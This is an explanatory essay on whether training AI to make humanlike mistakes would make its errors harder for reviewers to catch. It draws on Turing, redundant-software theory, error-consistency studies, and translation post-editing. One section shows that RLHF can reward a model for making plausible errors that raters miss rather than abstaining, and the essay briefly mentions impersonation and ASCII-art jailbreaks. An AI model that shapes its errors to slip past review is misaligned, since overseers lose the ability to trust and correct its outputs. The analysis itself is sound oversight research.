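# Could Training AI to Make Humanlike Mistakes Make Its Errors Harder to Catch?

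## What makes a mistake humanlike and how review fails

A humanlike mistake is an error by a machine that resembles the errors people make. The mathematician Alan Turing included one in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, in a sample dialogue for his imitation game. In this test, an interrogator types questions to a hidden respondent and tries to work out whether it is a person or a machine. The interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The respondent pauses for about 30 seconds and gives 105621, but the correct sum is 105721.

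Turing did not remark on the error, and it is easy to miss. In the tens column, 5 and 6 and a carried 1 make 12, so a 1 should be carried to the hundreds column. Someone who forgets to carry it writes a 6 there instead of a 7. Fokker, in *The Chess Example in Turing's Mind Paper is Really about Ambiguity*, calls the slip a hidden joke for the "(very) alert reader" and points out that a human calculator is likely to make exactly this mistake in a sum with confusingly many carries. Later in the article, Turing explains that a machine built for the imitation game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, since perfect accuracy would reveal that it was a machine. He adds that a mechanical fault would probably produce an unsuitable sort of mistake.

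People now check a great deal of text, code and advice from AI systems. Some writers propose training these systems to make mistakes that people can understand, because people have long practice in catching human error. But the same training might teach a model to make errors that look right, so that more of them get past the reviewer, meaning whoever checks an output before somebody uses or rewards it.

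Turing's machine did not need to hide its mistake. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* observes that a judge who spotted it would take the respondent for a person. The programmers of Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that reportedly passed the test in 2014, relied on the same effect. They gave it the character of a 13-year-old writing in his second language, and judges attributed its bad grammar to youth. In both cases, the mistake misleads someone who has noticed it. The problem for a reviewer is a mistake that nobody notices, and a mistake can be humanlike and still be noticed.

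### Humanlike, intelligible and plausible mistakes

A mistake can be humanlike because people also tend to get the same item wrong, or because it is a kind of mistake people make, whatever the item. The dropped carry is probably humanlike in both senses.

A mistake is intelligible if a reader can reconstruct its cause once someone has pointed it out. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) tried to do this systematically in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*. They used ARC, a collection of puzzles in which the solver works out from a few examples the rule that turns one coloured grid into another, then applies it to a new grid. For each of 6,261 different wrong answers that people had given, a language model proposed small edits to a program that solves the puzzle correctly. The researchers kept an edited program only if it reproduced the wrong answer exactly.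 They recovered 49.1% of people's wrong attempts this way, with just under three edited lines on average, and roughly the same share of AI models' wrong answers. In one puzzle, the correct rule picks out the least common object, while the program behind a frequent wrong answer picks out the rightmost one, a mistake that is easy to understand once explained.

The other half of the human errors yielded no such program, so the fact that a person made a mistake does not guarantee that another person can make sense of it. (Nor does a matching program prove how the solver got there, as LeGris and colleagues acknowledge. It is a rule that would have led to the same answer.)

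A plausible mistake looks right to a reviewer who has not yet found it. Most reviewers notice a conspicuous mistake, such as a crash or a page of garbled text, without looking for it. Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *AI Mismatches*, reviewed 774 uses of AI and compared them by, among other things, how easily people can detect the errors. Spelling mistakes in a word processor are easy to detect. Invented citations in legal motions that lawyers have drafted with ChatGPT are hard to detect, and a practitioner has to verify every reference and loses the time the tool was supposed to save. Plausibility therefore depends on the reader as well as on the text. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) attributes hidden errors to a combination of fluent wording, the reader's mental shortcuts and the burden of verification.

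The three properties often occur together, but any of them can be missing:

| Mistake | Humanlike | Intelligible | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped carry in a long sum | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misspelt common word | Yes | Yes | No |
| Invented legal citation, complete with page numbers | Hardly | Only in general terms | Yes |
| Counter that rolls over from 99999 to 00000 | No | Yes | No |
| Wrong count of a few mugs in a clear photograph | No | Seldom | Yes, to someone who has not seen the photograph |

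The mugs come from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 544 tasks that are easy for people and that make a strong model look absurd when it fails. One task asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of single attempts correctly. But when given four attempts at each task in a family of four closely related tasks, they made no errors only 85.8% of the time on average. The benchmark includes only tasks that at least one model had failed, so these figures show that un-humanlike mistakes persist in the best models but are weak evidence of how common they are in ordinary use.

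Such mistakes are conspicuous when the reviewer can see the picture, but in a written report "5 mugs" looks no worse than "4 mugs". The output has high checkability, meaning that it is easy to tell whether it is correct. People typically needed about a minute to solve one of the visual tasks. High checkability doesn't help, however, if the reviewer never opens the picture.

Intelligible mistakes may also be plausible more often than chance would suggest. Of the wrong attempts that LeGris and colleagues could reconstruct, 20.9% followed a rule that fits some of the worked examples and fails on others. In one set of 400 puzzles, 41% of these partial rules fit the first example or the first few and failed only on later ones. A reviewer who tests such a rule against the examples in order and stops early will find nothing wrong. The study did not test reviewers, so this is a conjecture. But a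 rule that explains most of the evidence is easy to reconstruct and easy to believe for much the same reason, and much of the dispute is about whether training can make mistakes easier to reconstruct without making them easier to believe.

### Catch rate and surviving errors

The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer recognises as wrong. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer accepts as correct, or one minus the catch rate. A "positive" here is the reviewer's approval. Surviving errors are those still present after review, and their number equals the number of errors before review times the false positive rate.

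A model can make fewer errors and still leave more of them for users to deal with after review. Suppose one model makes 100 errors in 1,000 outputs and reviewers catch 90% of them, so 10 reach users. A better model makes only 20 errors in 1,000 outputs, but they are harder to spot and reviewers catch 40%, so 12 reach users. If reviewers caught 60% instead, only eight would reach users, fewer than with the first model even though review had become much less effective. Neither the catch rate nor an accuracy score is enough on its own to determine which model leaves users better off.

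Human judgment also enters earlier, when developers train the model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's outputs. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, because asking people about every output would be slow and expensive. They adjust the first model so that its outputs score highly with the reward model. The score measures approval, so a wrong answer that raters accept as correct scores as well as a right one, and it scores worse only if they catch the error. A model can therefore improve its score by being right more often or by making errors that are harder to notice, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

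### When the AI and the reviewer fail on the same items

Engineers working on redundant software in the 1980s identified a further problem that an average catch rate does not show. Designers of safety-critical systems sometimes have separate teams write programs to the same specification, so that one program can compensate for a fault in another. If two programs each fail once in a thousand runs, and their failures are independent, both should fail on the same run only once in a million runs.

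Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this is too optimistic even if the teams never communicate. Let θ(x) be the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on input x. For any one input, two separately written programs fail together with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, with E for the average, this becomes

E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

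The first term is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The second is the variance of difficulty across inputs, which is never negative and is zero only if every input that occurs is equally hard. When one program fails, that is evidence that the input is hard, so the other is more likely to have failed too. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a made-up example with five inputs, in which a single program fails on 0.58% of runs. If two programs failed independently, they would fail together on about 0.003% of runs. The actual figure in the example is 0.37%, about a hundred times higher.

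Experiments support this dependence. Littlewood and colleagues report that John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written and ran each on a million test cases. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Even so, systems that took the majority verdict of three versions were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions. A second check with the same weak spots as the first therefore helps less than independence would imply, but it is usually still worth having.

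Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller generalised the result in 1989, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, to versions that teams develop by different methods, so that what is hard for one need not be hard for the other. The variance then gives way to a covariance, a measure of whether two quantities tend to be high on the same items. Their formula carries over to an AI system and its reviewer. Let a(x) be the chance that the AI errs on item x, and h(x) the chance that the reviewer misses an error there. An error survives on item x with probability a(x)h(x), and the share of all outputs that are surviving errors is

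E[ah] = E[a]E[h] + Cov(a,h).

Suppose half the items are easy to review and half are hard. The reviewer misses 10% of errors on easy items and 50% on hard ones, so E[h] is 30%. The AI errs on 10% of items overall. Everything then depends on where those errors fall:

| Where the AI errs | Covariance | Surviving errors, as a share of all outputs | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly, on 10% of easy and 10% of hard items | 0 | 3% | 70% |
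| Only on hard items (20% of them) | +2 points | 5% | 50% |
| Only on easy items (20% of them) | −2 points | 1% | 90% |

The AI's accuracy and the reviewer's skill are the same in every row. A company that tested its reviewers with errors spread evenly over the items would measure a catch rate of 70%, which could be far from the rate in practice. A model that errs only on hard items would have to cut its error rate from 10% to 6% to let through as few errors as the model with evenly spread errors, and to 2% to let through as few as the one that errs only on easy items.

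A reviewer should therefore hope for a negative covariance, which means that the AI tends to make mistakes on cases people are likely to get right. Software engineers have found this difficult to obtain. Littlewood and Miller calculated a positive correlation from the Knight and Leveson data and a negative one from another experiment, which Littlewood and colleagues describe as "rather a contrived one". They conclude that, in practice, the level of dependence has to be measured rather than assumed. An AI and a person differ more than two teams of programmers do, which gives some hope of a low or negative covariance. Training that makes the AI's mistakes more humanlike could reduce this advantage.

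Applying the formula to review instead of software raises two complications. The first is that h(x) concerns missing an error rather than making one. People may often get a puzzle wrong and still recognise a wrong solution immediately. Errors on items that people find hard to solve will raise the covariance only to the extent that those items are also hard to check. This seems likely when the same cue misleads both solver and checker, and much less likely when the answer can be tested quickly.

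The second complication is that the derivation multiplies a(x) by h(x), which assumes that the chance of a miss on a given item does not depend on which wrong answer the AI gives. But one wrong answer to a question may be absurd and another convincing. If training moves a model from the absurd answer to the convincing one, h(x) rises even if the model errs on the same items as before. Humanlike training could therefore increase surviving errors in two ways, by shifting errors to items where reviewers are weak or by making the errors on every item more convincing.

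### Measuring whether errors coincide

Researchers who want to know whether a model errs on the same items as people mostly use error consistency, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced for image recognition. Simply counting agreements will not do, because two deciders who are both right most of the time agree on most items whatever their methods. The measure corrects for this. The observed overlap is the share of items on which both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂, the overlap to expect by chance is

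expected = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂),

and error consistency is Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic of agreement between raters:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

A κ of 1 means that the two err on exactly the same items, 0 means no more overlap than chance, and a negative value means that they tend to err on different items. If two deciders are each right on 90% of items, their expected overlap is 82%. If they are both right or both wrong on 91%, κ is 0.09 divided by 0.18, or 0.5, and both are wrong on 5.5% of items, compared with 1% by chance. Observed minus expected overlap equals twice the covariance between the two sets of errors, which links κ directly to the joint-failure formula.

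Geirhos and colleagues compared people with sixteen convolutional neural networks, then the usual design for image recognition. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories. Agreement on which pictures were hard was well beyond chance among people and even higher among the networks. Between people and networks, it was close to chance (κ near zero) on line drawings and on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The result is six years old and concerns a different type of system from today's language models, but it shows that high accuracy does not by itself produce humanlike errors.

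Careless or tired participants can distort κ. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), which compares people and language models on everyday reasoning problems, considers whether people's low accuracy reflects inattention or guessing. Such errors fall roughly at random across items and would push κ towards zero even if the person and the model reason alike. Fatigue can instead raise κ. If everyone sees the items in the same order and tires towards the end, errors will coincide on the last items simply because people are tired, so Geirhos and colleagues recommend shuffling the order for each participant.

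A more basic limitation is that κ is calculated only from whether each answer is right or wrong. Two deciders who give different wrong answers to the same question count as agreeing, so κ captures the first sense of "humanlike" but not the second. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) partly fills this gap by measuring how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It finds more such agreement between models with high overall accuracy, and between models from the same developer. When a company uses one language model to review another, the reviewing model may therefore accept an error because it would have made the same one. For human reviewers, neither measure can replace a test of h(x), which requires showing people wrong outputs and counting how many they accept.

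## The proposal to penalise mistakes people cannot make sense of

*AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, a January 2025 essay on Schneier on Security by the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, bases the proposal on the defences institutions already have against human error. Casinos rotate their dealers because people make mistakes when they do one task for too long. Hospital staff write on a patient's limb before surgery so that the surgeon operates on the right one, and count instruments to make sure none is left inside the body. Copyediting, double-entry bookkeeping and courts of appeal are further examples.

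According to Schneier and Sanders, people can guess fairly well when and where other people will go wrong. Human errors cluster at the edges of a person's knowledge, so someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too. People make more mistakes when they are tired or distracted. They also tend to admit ignorance in the areas where they make mistakes, so someone who is bad at calculus is likely to answer a calculus question with "I don't know". Schneier and Sanders found none of these patterns in language models. A model might be as likely to get calculus wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats, and it is just as confident when it is wrong. A company that wants a model's help with a business problem therefore has to be sure both that the model understands what makes a product profitable and that it "won't forget what money is".

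Schneier and Sanders say engineers could respond by either building new checks for the mistakes models actually make or building models whose mistakes are more humanlike. For the second option, they suggest adapting RLHF so that a model loses more reward for less intelligible mistakes. They do not say how large the penalty should be or who would judge intelligibility, and the proposal's effects depend heavily on both.

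### Why predictable mistakes are easier to catch

The case for humanlike mistakes is strongest when a reviewer cannot check everything. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. The reviewer has time to examine 200 closely and catches 90% of the errors among those. If the errors are spread evenly, 20 will be in the 200 she examines, and she will catch 18. But if 80 of the errors fall in the 200 outputs on one topic, and she knows the model is weak on that topic, she can examine those outputs and catch 72. Surviving errors drop from 82 to 28, although the model is no more accurate and the reviewer is no more skilled. In the joint-failure formula, the covariance is now negative.

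This benefit comes from knowing where the errors are, whereas a penalty on unintelligible mistakes affects how understandable each error is once somebody has found it. A model could learn to make understandable mistakes and still make them on every topic with full confidence. To get errors that cluster or come with a warning, trainers would have to reward those properties directly.

Not all the traditional defences need mistakes to be humanlike. Rotating casino dealers works because people get tired, but counting surgical instruments works whatever the reason someone left one behind. Double-entry bookkeeping exposes a mismatch between two accounts whether a clerk or a language model caused it. Strange errors most weaken the defences that rely on a person's sense of where to look, such as a senior colleague skimming a draft.

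It is also debatable how orderly human mistakes are. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who did much to make systematic biases famous, thought that people had come to overrate them as an explanation. In *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics"* (2019), he holds that most human errors are "better viewed as random noise". People respond differently to the same material when they see it twice. His evidence includes a well-known result in which researchers fit a simple equation to a large number of a clinician's predictions, without using the true outcomes. The equation then predicts the outcomes better than the clinician does, because it keeps the consistent part of the clinician's judgment and drops the variation.

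If Kahneman is right, the contrast between regular human errors and random machine errors is exaggerated. His example also suggests that a model trained on human judgments may, like the equation, lose people's random errors and keep their systematic ones. Because people share the systematic errors, a human reviewer is most likely to repeat those.

Random errors have another advantage for reviewers, who can expose them by repeating a question. One of the new checks that Schneier and Sanders describe is to ask a model the same question many times in slightly different words and combine the answers. This is practical because a model, unlike a person, does not get tired or annoyed. The method works well against errors that depend on the wording, but if the model makes the same mistake every time, the answers will agree and all be wrong. More regular mistakes would therefore help a reviewer decide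 where to look but make this automatic check less useful.

### Errors that people would not make

The proposal is appealing largely because absurd mistakes look so bad. In *Daniel Kahneman*, an Observer interview by Adams (2021), the psychologist says that when artificial intelligence makes a mistake, it "looks completely foolish to humans or almost evil". A natural first demand is that a machine avoid such mistakes, even if it makes others.

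Ricardo Baeza-Yates and Marina Estévez-Almenzar formally defined such mistakes in 2022, and *Human Reliance on Decision Support Systems in High-Risk Scenarios* (Estévez Almenzar, 2025) presents the definition in a chapter based on their paper. Non-human errors are the items that a machine gets wrong, minus those that people also get wrong. Baeza-Yates and Estévez-Almenzar want developers to address these errors first, even if accuracy falls somewhat, because people find unexpected errors hard to explain and control.

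They illustrate the idea with a lift. Most people would avoid one with a sign reading "Works 99% of the time". More would step in if they read on the sign that the lift fails 1% of the time and stops when it does. The failure rate is the same, but passengers can now judge the consequences. This is a good argument for predictable failure but a weaker one for humanlike failure, because a stopped lift is easy to notice. The closest equivalent in a language model would be declining to answer.

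Non-human errors are by definition on items that people get right, so a reviewer who works through such an item has a good chance of catching the error. A developer who removes non-human errors first is therefore removing the ones reviewers are most likely to catch, which is an inefficient way to reduce the number that get past review. It may still be the right priority if nobody reviews the output, or if the absurd errors do the most damage.

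The same group's work on face recognition reflects this. *A Comparison of Human and Machine Learning Errors in Face Recognition* (Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo, 2025) describes the ideal as a machine whose hard cases are easy for the human operator, and the worst case as a machine that finds exactly the same cases hard. The researchers took two systems that decide whether two photographs show the same person, and had three people judge each of 363 pairs that the systems had got wrong and 180 that they had got right. People rarely mistook two different individuals for the same one. They found it easier to correct a mistake that only one system had made than a mistake that both had made, which suggests that some pairs are hard for everybody. The researchers also ask whether a close resemblance between human and machine errors affects how well people can judge a model's accuracy.

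To apply the set definition strictly, a researcher has to find out what people get wrong. Baeza-Yates and Estévez-Almenzar took a shortcut when they tested their idea on photographs of 37 breeds of cats and dogs. As Estévez Almenzar explains, they counted any confusion between a cat and a dog as non-human and set aside confusions between breeds. One network labelled a Chihuahua as an Abyssinian cat with 46% confidence. The shortcut is reasonable for pets, since few people would confuse the two species in a clear picture. But it relies on how different two categories are, and people sometimes confuse very different categories, especially in medicine.

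### Whether machine mistakes are still strange

Schneier and Sanders acknowledge that some odd behaviour in language models has a human counterpart. Small changes in the wording of a question can change a model's answer, and pollsters see the same in people. Models tend to guess familiar place names such as "America" when the question is about somewhere less well known, much as people rely on whatever comes to mind first. Some tricks for getting a model to break its rules, such as pretending to be someone else, also work on people, though others would not, such as spelling out a dangerous request in pictures made of typed characters.

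As the impersonation example shows, people can lack a good defence against a weakness even when it is humanlike and familiar. People have known about impostors for a very long time and still fall for them.

By November 2026 the contrast between human and machine errors had become harder to maintain, at least for abstract puzzles. LeGris and colleagues reconstructed wrong answers to the ARC grid puzzles as short programs and compared people's errors with those of two reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B. They ran GPT-OSS-120B at low, medium and high reasoning effort, a setting that determines how much it reasons before answering. The most common error among people was to apply the right operation using the wrong feature, such as an object's position instead of its rarity. This accounted for 45% of the human errors that the researchers could reconstruct. It was also the models' most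 common error, at 43% to 64%.

LeGris and colleagues then trained classifiers to tell from the reconstructed program whether a person or a model had made the error. They scored the classifiers on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The results depended on how accurate the model was:

| Model and reasoning effort | Accuracy on the puzzles | How well classifiers told its errors from human ones |
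|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, low and medium | 25% and 51% | 0.68 to 0.77 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high | 72% | 0.57 to 0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 0.58 to 0.61 |

People solved about 60% on a single attempt. For the two configurations that beat this score, the classifiers did not reliably do better than chance. The errors of GPT-OSS-120B became harder to tell from human ones merely because the model reasoned for longer, without any penalty for unintelligible mistakes.

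Models were still two to three times as likely as people to introduce stray arithmetic, while people more often skipped a drawing or colouring step. The comparison also favours the models more than it may appear to, because it covers only 56 puzzles that people and every model configuration had got wrong at least once, and it leaves out errors that the researchers could not reconstruct, which probably include any really bizarre ones.

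People and models still failed on different puzzles. The correlation between people's and a model's success rates on each puzzle was only 0.30 to 0.34, while the model configurations correlated with each other at 0.49 to 0.82. So the models' errors did cluster, contrary to the 2025 description, but around puzzles that are hard for models. This combination is fairly good for a reviewer, who sees familiar kinds of mistakes on puzzles she may well be able to solve, though it is not ideal because the correlation is still positive. The study did not measure confidence, so it does not address the complaint that models fail without admitting ignorance.

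Less reassuringly, the more accurate models produced wrong rules that fitted more of the evidence. Partial rules, which might satisfy a reviewer who stops checking early, made up 20% of the reconstructed errors for GPT-OSS-120B at low effort and 40% for Qwen3.5-27B.

### Whether training can make errors more humanlike

Chess offers a clear example of training that does this on purpose. Developers usually train chess engines to win, but the developers of Maia, a 2020 engine, trained neural networks on millions of online games to predict the move that a person of a given rating would play, including blunders. Maia matches human moves more often than engines built to win do. Some vision researchers similarly train image classifiers on the full distribution of labels that people give each picture, so that the classifiers learn which pictures people find ambiguous.

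These methods imitate people, which is easier to set up than the penalty Schneier and Sanders propose. Records of chess games contain the human mistakes, so nobody has to judge whether a mistake is intelligible. But a system that reproduces human mistakes also makes them as often as people do. That suits a sparring partner, which is what many chess players want from Maia, but not an adviser. A developer who wants a highly accurate model whose few remaining errors are humanlike cannot get it by imitation alone.

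Training that improves a model can also make its errors less humanlike. Language models have tended to recall the beginning and end of a long document better than the middle, as people do. Schneier and Sanders report that models trained on more examples of retrieving information from long texts recall it more evenly. Ordinary improvements in accuracy can evidently make mistakes either more or less humanlike, so a developer who wants humanlike mistakes may have to give up some improvements.

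### What the penalty rewards

The proposal's effects depend on how a model would respond to it. Suppose that in training a correct answer earns +1, an abstention earns 0, an intelligible error earns −p, and an unintelligible error earns −q, where q is larger than p. Take a model that has a chance c of being right and can always make its errors intelligible. If it answers, its expected reward is

c − (1 − c)p.

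This is better than abstaining when c is greater than p/(1 + p). With p = 1, the model should answer if it has more than a 50% chance of being right. With p = 0.25, it should answer if it has more than a 20% chance. The larger penalty q does not appear in the condition because a model that has learned to avoid unintelligible errors never incurs it.

The way the trainers create the difference between p and q therefore matters. Suppose the penalty for every error was originally 1. If they raise the penalty for unintelligible errors to 2 and change nothing else, the threshold for answering stays at 50%. If they instead reduce the penalty for intelligible errors to 0.25, the threshold falls to 20%, and the model will start to answer questions on which it used to abstain. On a question where it has a 30% chance of being right, the average score for answering rises from −0.4 to +0.125. Seven in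 ten of those answers will be wrong. Reducing the penalty for intelligible errors would thus discourage the model from admitting ignorance, which is one of the human habits that Schneier and Sanders want models to have.

So far the calculation assumes that the trainers recognise every error. They may come close to this in mathematics or programming, where they can check answers automatically. Human raters will miss some errors, and a rater can hardly judge how intelligible an error is without having noticed it. Let d be the probability that raters catch a plausible error. Since a missed error earns the full reward, a plausible wrong answer earns, on average,

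(1 − d) − dp.

At d = 0.5 and p = 0.25, this comes to +0.375. Abstaining scores 0, so the model does better by answering even when it has no chance of being right. To remove this incentive, p would have to be greater than (1 − d)/d, which is 1 if raters catch half of the plausible errors and 3 if they catch a quarter. If raters catch half, trainers would need p = 3 to bring the threshold for answering back to 50%.

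For simplicity, let the unintelligible errors be the conspicuous ones, and suppose raters catch them 95% of the time. If q = 1, such an error earns −0.90 on average, almost 1.3 less than the plausible one. Even if both kinds of error carried the same penalty of 0.25, the conspicuous error would earn about −0.19 and the plausible error would still earn +0.375. An extra penalty on conspicuous errors therefore strengthens an incentive that RLHF already creates.

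A rater is probably least likely to catch a mistake she would have made herself. A reader commenting on Schneier and Sanders's essay recalled an eight-hour licensing exam in which many of the wrong options were built from common slips in calculation or reasoning. A candidate who made one of these humanlike mistakes would find his answer among the choices, matching to three decimal places, and take this as confirmation that he was right.

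Trainers can avoid rewarding missed errors by applying the penalty only to questions with known answers. They would tell the rater that an answer is wrong and ask only whether she can see how somebody might have arrived at it. This is probably the best version of the proposal. Training would still not reward the model for making its errors easy to notice, because the rater is told about every error. How often users notice them would depend on how often intelligible errors are also plausible.

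### Removing mistakes and converting them

When a penalty on unintelligible mistakes succeeds, the model may have learned to give the right answer, or it may have learned to make an intelligible mistake instead. The difference is large when people review the model's answers. Suppose a model makes 60 conspicuous errors, of which reviewers catch 95%, and 40 plausible errors, of which they catch 50%. The reviewers miss three conspicuous errors and 20 plausible ones.

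| Effect of training | Conspicuous errors | Plausible errors | Catch rate | Surviving errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 77% | 23 |
| Removes the conspicuous errors | 0 | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| Converts them into plausible errors | 0 | 100 | 50% | 50 |

In both cases, conspicuous errors fall to zero and the catch rate falls to 50%. The catch rate looks equally bad whether the training has helped or done harm, so a developer can tell the two outcomes apart only by counting the errors that remain.

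Real training would probably remove some conspicuous errors and convert others. With these catch rates, removing a conspicuous error prevents 0.05 surviving errors on average, while converting one adds 0.45, so it takes nine removals to make up for one conversion. If training removed 54 of the 60 conspicuous errors and converted the other six, as many errors would survive as before. Conversion does no such harm if the new error is intelligible but still easy to spot, like a misspelt common word.

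*Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates, 2026) reports figures that can be used to calculate the balance between removal and conversion, although its method corrects a trained model's answers without retraining the model. One model classifies an image. A second uses the probabilities the first assigned to each label to estimate whether the answer is wrong. If it flags an error, a third estimates whether that error is humanlike or non-human. The researchers define a non-human error as a confusion between two broad categories, such as benign and malignant skin lesions, and accept that doctors make some of these errors too. For a suspected non-human error, the system switches to the most probable label in the opposite category, for example from a benign lesion to a malignant one.

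They tested the method on three sets of images. The net changes were:

| Images | Number tested | Non-human errors | Correct answers | Humanlike errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 18,500 | −141 | +143 | −2 |
| Skin lesions | 1,512 | −75 | +64 | +11 |
| Prostate tissue | 2,122 | −24 | +16 | +8 |

With the pets, none of the eliminated non-human errors were replaced by humanlike ones. With the skin lesions, about one in seven were, and with the prostate tissue, one in three. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates welcome the increase in humanlike errors because, they say, the system has turned dangerous failures into "mild and intelligible mistakes". Naming the wrong type of skin cancer is indeed usually better than calling a cancer benign.

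The skin lesion results are less favourable on this point. All of the reduction in non-human errors came from fewer false alarms. Benign lesions that the system called malignant fell from 153 to 75, but malignant lesions that it called benign rose slightly, from 67 to 70. On prostate tissue, missed cancers fell from 136 to 115. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates did not test how often doctors would notice the remaining errors. If a pathologist is quicker to question a benign result than a slightly wrong cancer grade, some of the benefit of the milder errors would be lost in review.

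## Translation editors after machine errors became humanlike

Translation is one of the few trades in which people were already correcting machine output when the nature of its errors changed. Many translators now work as post-editors, correcting a machine's draft instead of translating the text themselves. Around 2016, major translation systems began to switch from statistical to neural methods, and their drafts started to read much more like human writing. Nobody designed the neural systems to make humanlike mistakes, so the switch does not directly test Schneier and Sanders's penalty, but it let researchers compare how well editors corrected drafts before and after.

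### Why neural translations read fluently

A statistical translation system learns from millions of sentence pairs how short phrases in one language correspond to phrases in another. To translate a new sentence, it cuts the sentence into phrases, translates each one, tries different orders and keeps the combination with the highest score. Part of the score reflects how natural the wording is, but typically over only about five words at a time. In an example from *A Comparative Quality Evaluation of PBSMT and NMT using Professional Translators* (Castilho, Moorkens and colleagues, 2017), the statistical system's German version of "Would you send just 10 materials that are the most suitable" left out the verb "send".

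A neural system uses a single network to read the whole sentence and generate the translation piece by piece, based on both the original and what it has generated so far. This helps it keep word order and grammatical endings consistent. Unlike a statistical system, it does not have to account for every phrase of the original, and it can produce a fluent sentence with a different meaning. Another sentence in the same comparison is a question about what happens if a medical resident or student wants to opt out of doing abortions. The statistical Greek version had faulty grammar but kept the idea of opting out. In the fluent neural version, the person wants to opt to do them. An editor who reads only the Greek has no reason to check the neural version, although the faulty grammar is a reason to check the statistical one.

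### Fewer errors, and a smaller share corrected

The most direct comparison of editors before and after the change is Yamada's 2019 paper, *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators*, which repeated an experiment he had run in 2014. In the original, 43 students in Japan edited Google's statistical translation of a 486-word English text about Steve Jobs from Wikipedia. In the repeat, 28 students edited Google's neural translation of the same text into Japanese, produced in June 2017. The students were not translation majors and had spent only two or three class sessions on post-editing. Yamada marked the errors in each raw translation as major or minor and counted how many major errors each student corrected.

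| | Statistical draft, 43 students | Neural draft, 28 students |
|---|---|---|
| Major errors in the draft | 31 | 10 |
| Minor errors in the draft | 12 | 17 |
| Major errors corrected, on average | 24.1 (77.7%) | 6.8 (68%) |
| Major errors left, on average | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| Range of correction rates | 41% to 93% | 40% to 90% |

The students corrected a smaller share of the errors in the neural drafts, 68%, but their finished translations contained fewer than half as many errors as those made from statistical drafts. If they had corrected the 10 neural errors at the same rate as the statistical ones, about 2.2 would have remained. The lower correction rate therefore added roughly one error per text, while starting with 10 errors instead of 31 reduced the total by almost five. The correction rate would have had to fall to 31% for the translations from neural drafts to end up with as many errors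 as those from statistical drafts.

Yamada attributes the lower rate to differences in the kinds of errors in the two drafts. Mistranslations that distorted the content made up 42% of the students' errors when they translated from scratch, and were also the most frequent errors in both machine drafts. But the statistical draft also had many untranslated words, overly literal phrases and mistakes in syntax and particles, which people find easy to detect and fix. The neural draft's errors were distributed much like the students' own, except that a higher share were wrong terms. Yamada argues that editors and a translation system should make up for each other's weaknesses, which the students and the neural system could not do because they had the same ones. In the joint-failure formula, these shared weaknesses would appear as a higher covariance.

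His best example is a sentence about Apple's search for an operating system. In the English text, after Apple failed to deliver its own, "Gil Amelio turned to NeXT Computer". In the neural translation, Amelio moved to NeXT, as if he had changed jobs. The Japanese sounds natural, and most students overlooked the mistake. This sentence contained 38% of all errors left after editing, and the students changed it less than they changed the average sentence.

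Another sentence accounted for 14% of the remaining errors, but for a different reason. In the English text, Jobs is credited as an executive producer of *Toy Story*, but in the neural translation he "became a member" as one. Students edited this sentence more than average, and some replaced the phrase with one meaning that he invested money. They apparently noticed something was wrong but could not work out what the text should say. A correction rate therefore understates the share of errors that reviewers notice, because it counts errors they noticed but failed to fix as missed.

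### Whether the errors became harder or the easy ones disappeared

The same two sentences had also caused the most trouble in 2014. Two other sentences that had been difficult in the statistical draft were not difficult in the neural one. The neural system seems to have removed errors more than it turned conspicuous errors into plausible ones. In the extreme case, if the 10 neural errors were 10 of the original 31 and were equally hard to correct in both years, the students of 2014 would have corrected the other 21 at a rate of 82%. Removing those 21 would then have lowered the overall correction rate without any error becoming harder to correct. Yamada does not trace individual errors from one draft to the other, so some conspicuous errors may also have become plausible ones.

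The drop is also uncertain. The neural draft had only 10 major errors, so the difference of about 10 percentage points amounts to one error per student, and the sentence about Amelio could account for most of it. The comparison involved two different groups of people, three years apart, editing a single text. In his conclusion, Yamada describes the difference in correction rates as not significant, then explains why the neural rate was poorer. He reports no test of the difference.

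His explanation also has a gap. He compared how often each category of error occurred, which shows that the neural errors were humanlike in kind but not that students would have mistranslated the same phrases. He attributes the students' difficulty with both sentences to their limited English and notes that, by one estimate, neural systems of the time would have outscored them on a standard English test. A reviewer less proficient than the system will miss errors whether or not they are humanlike.

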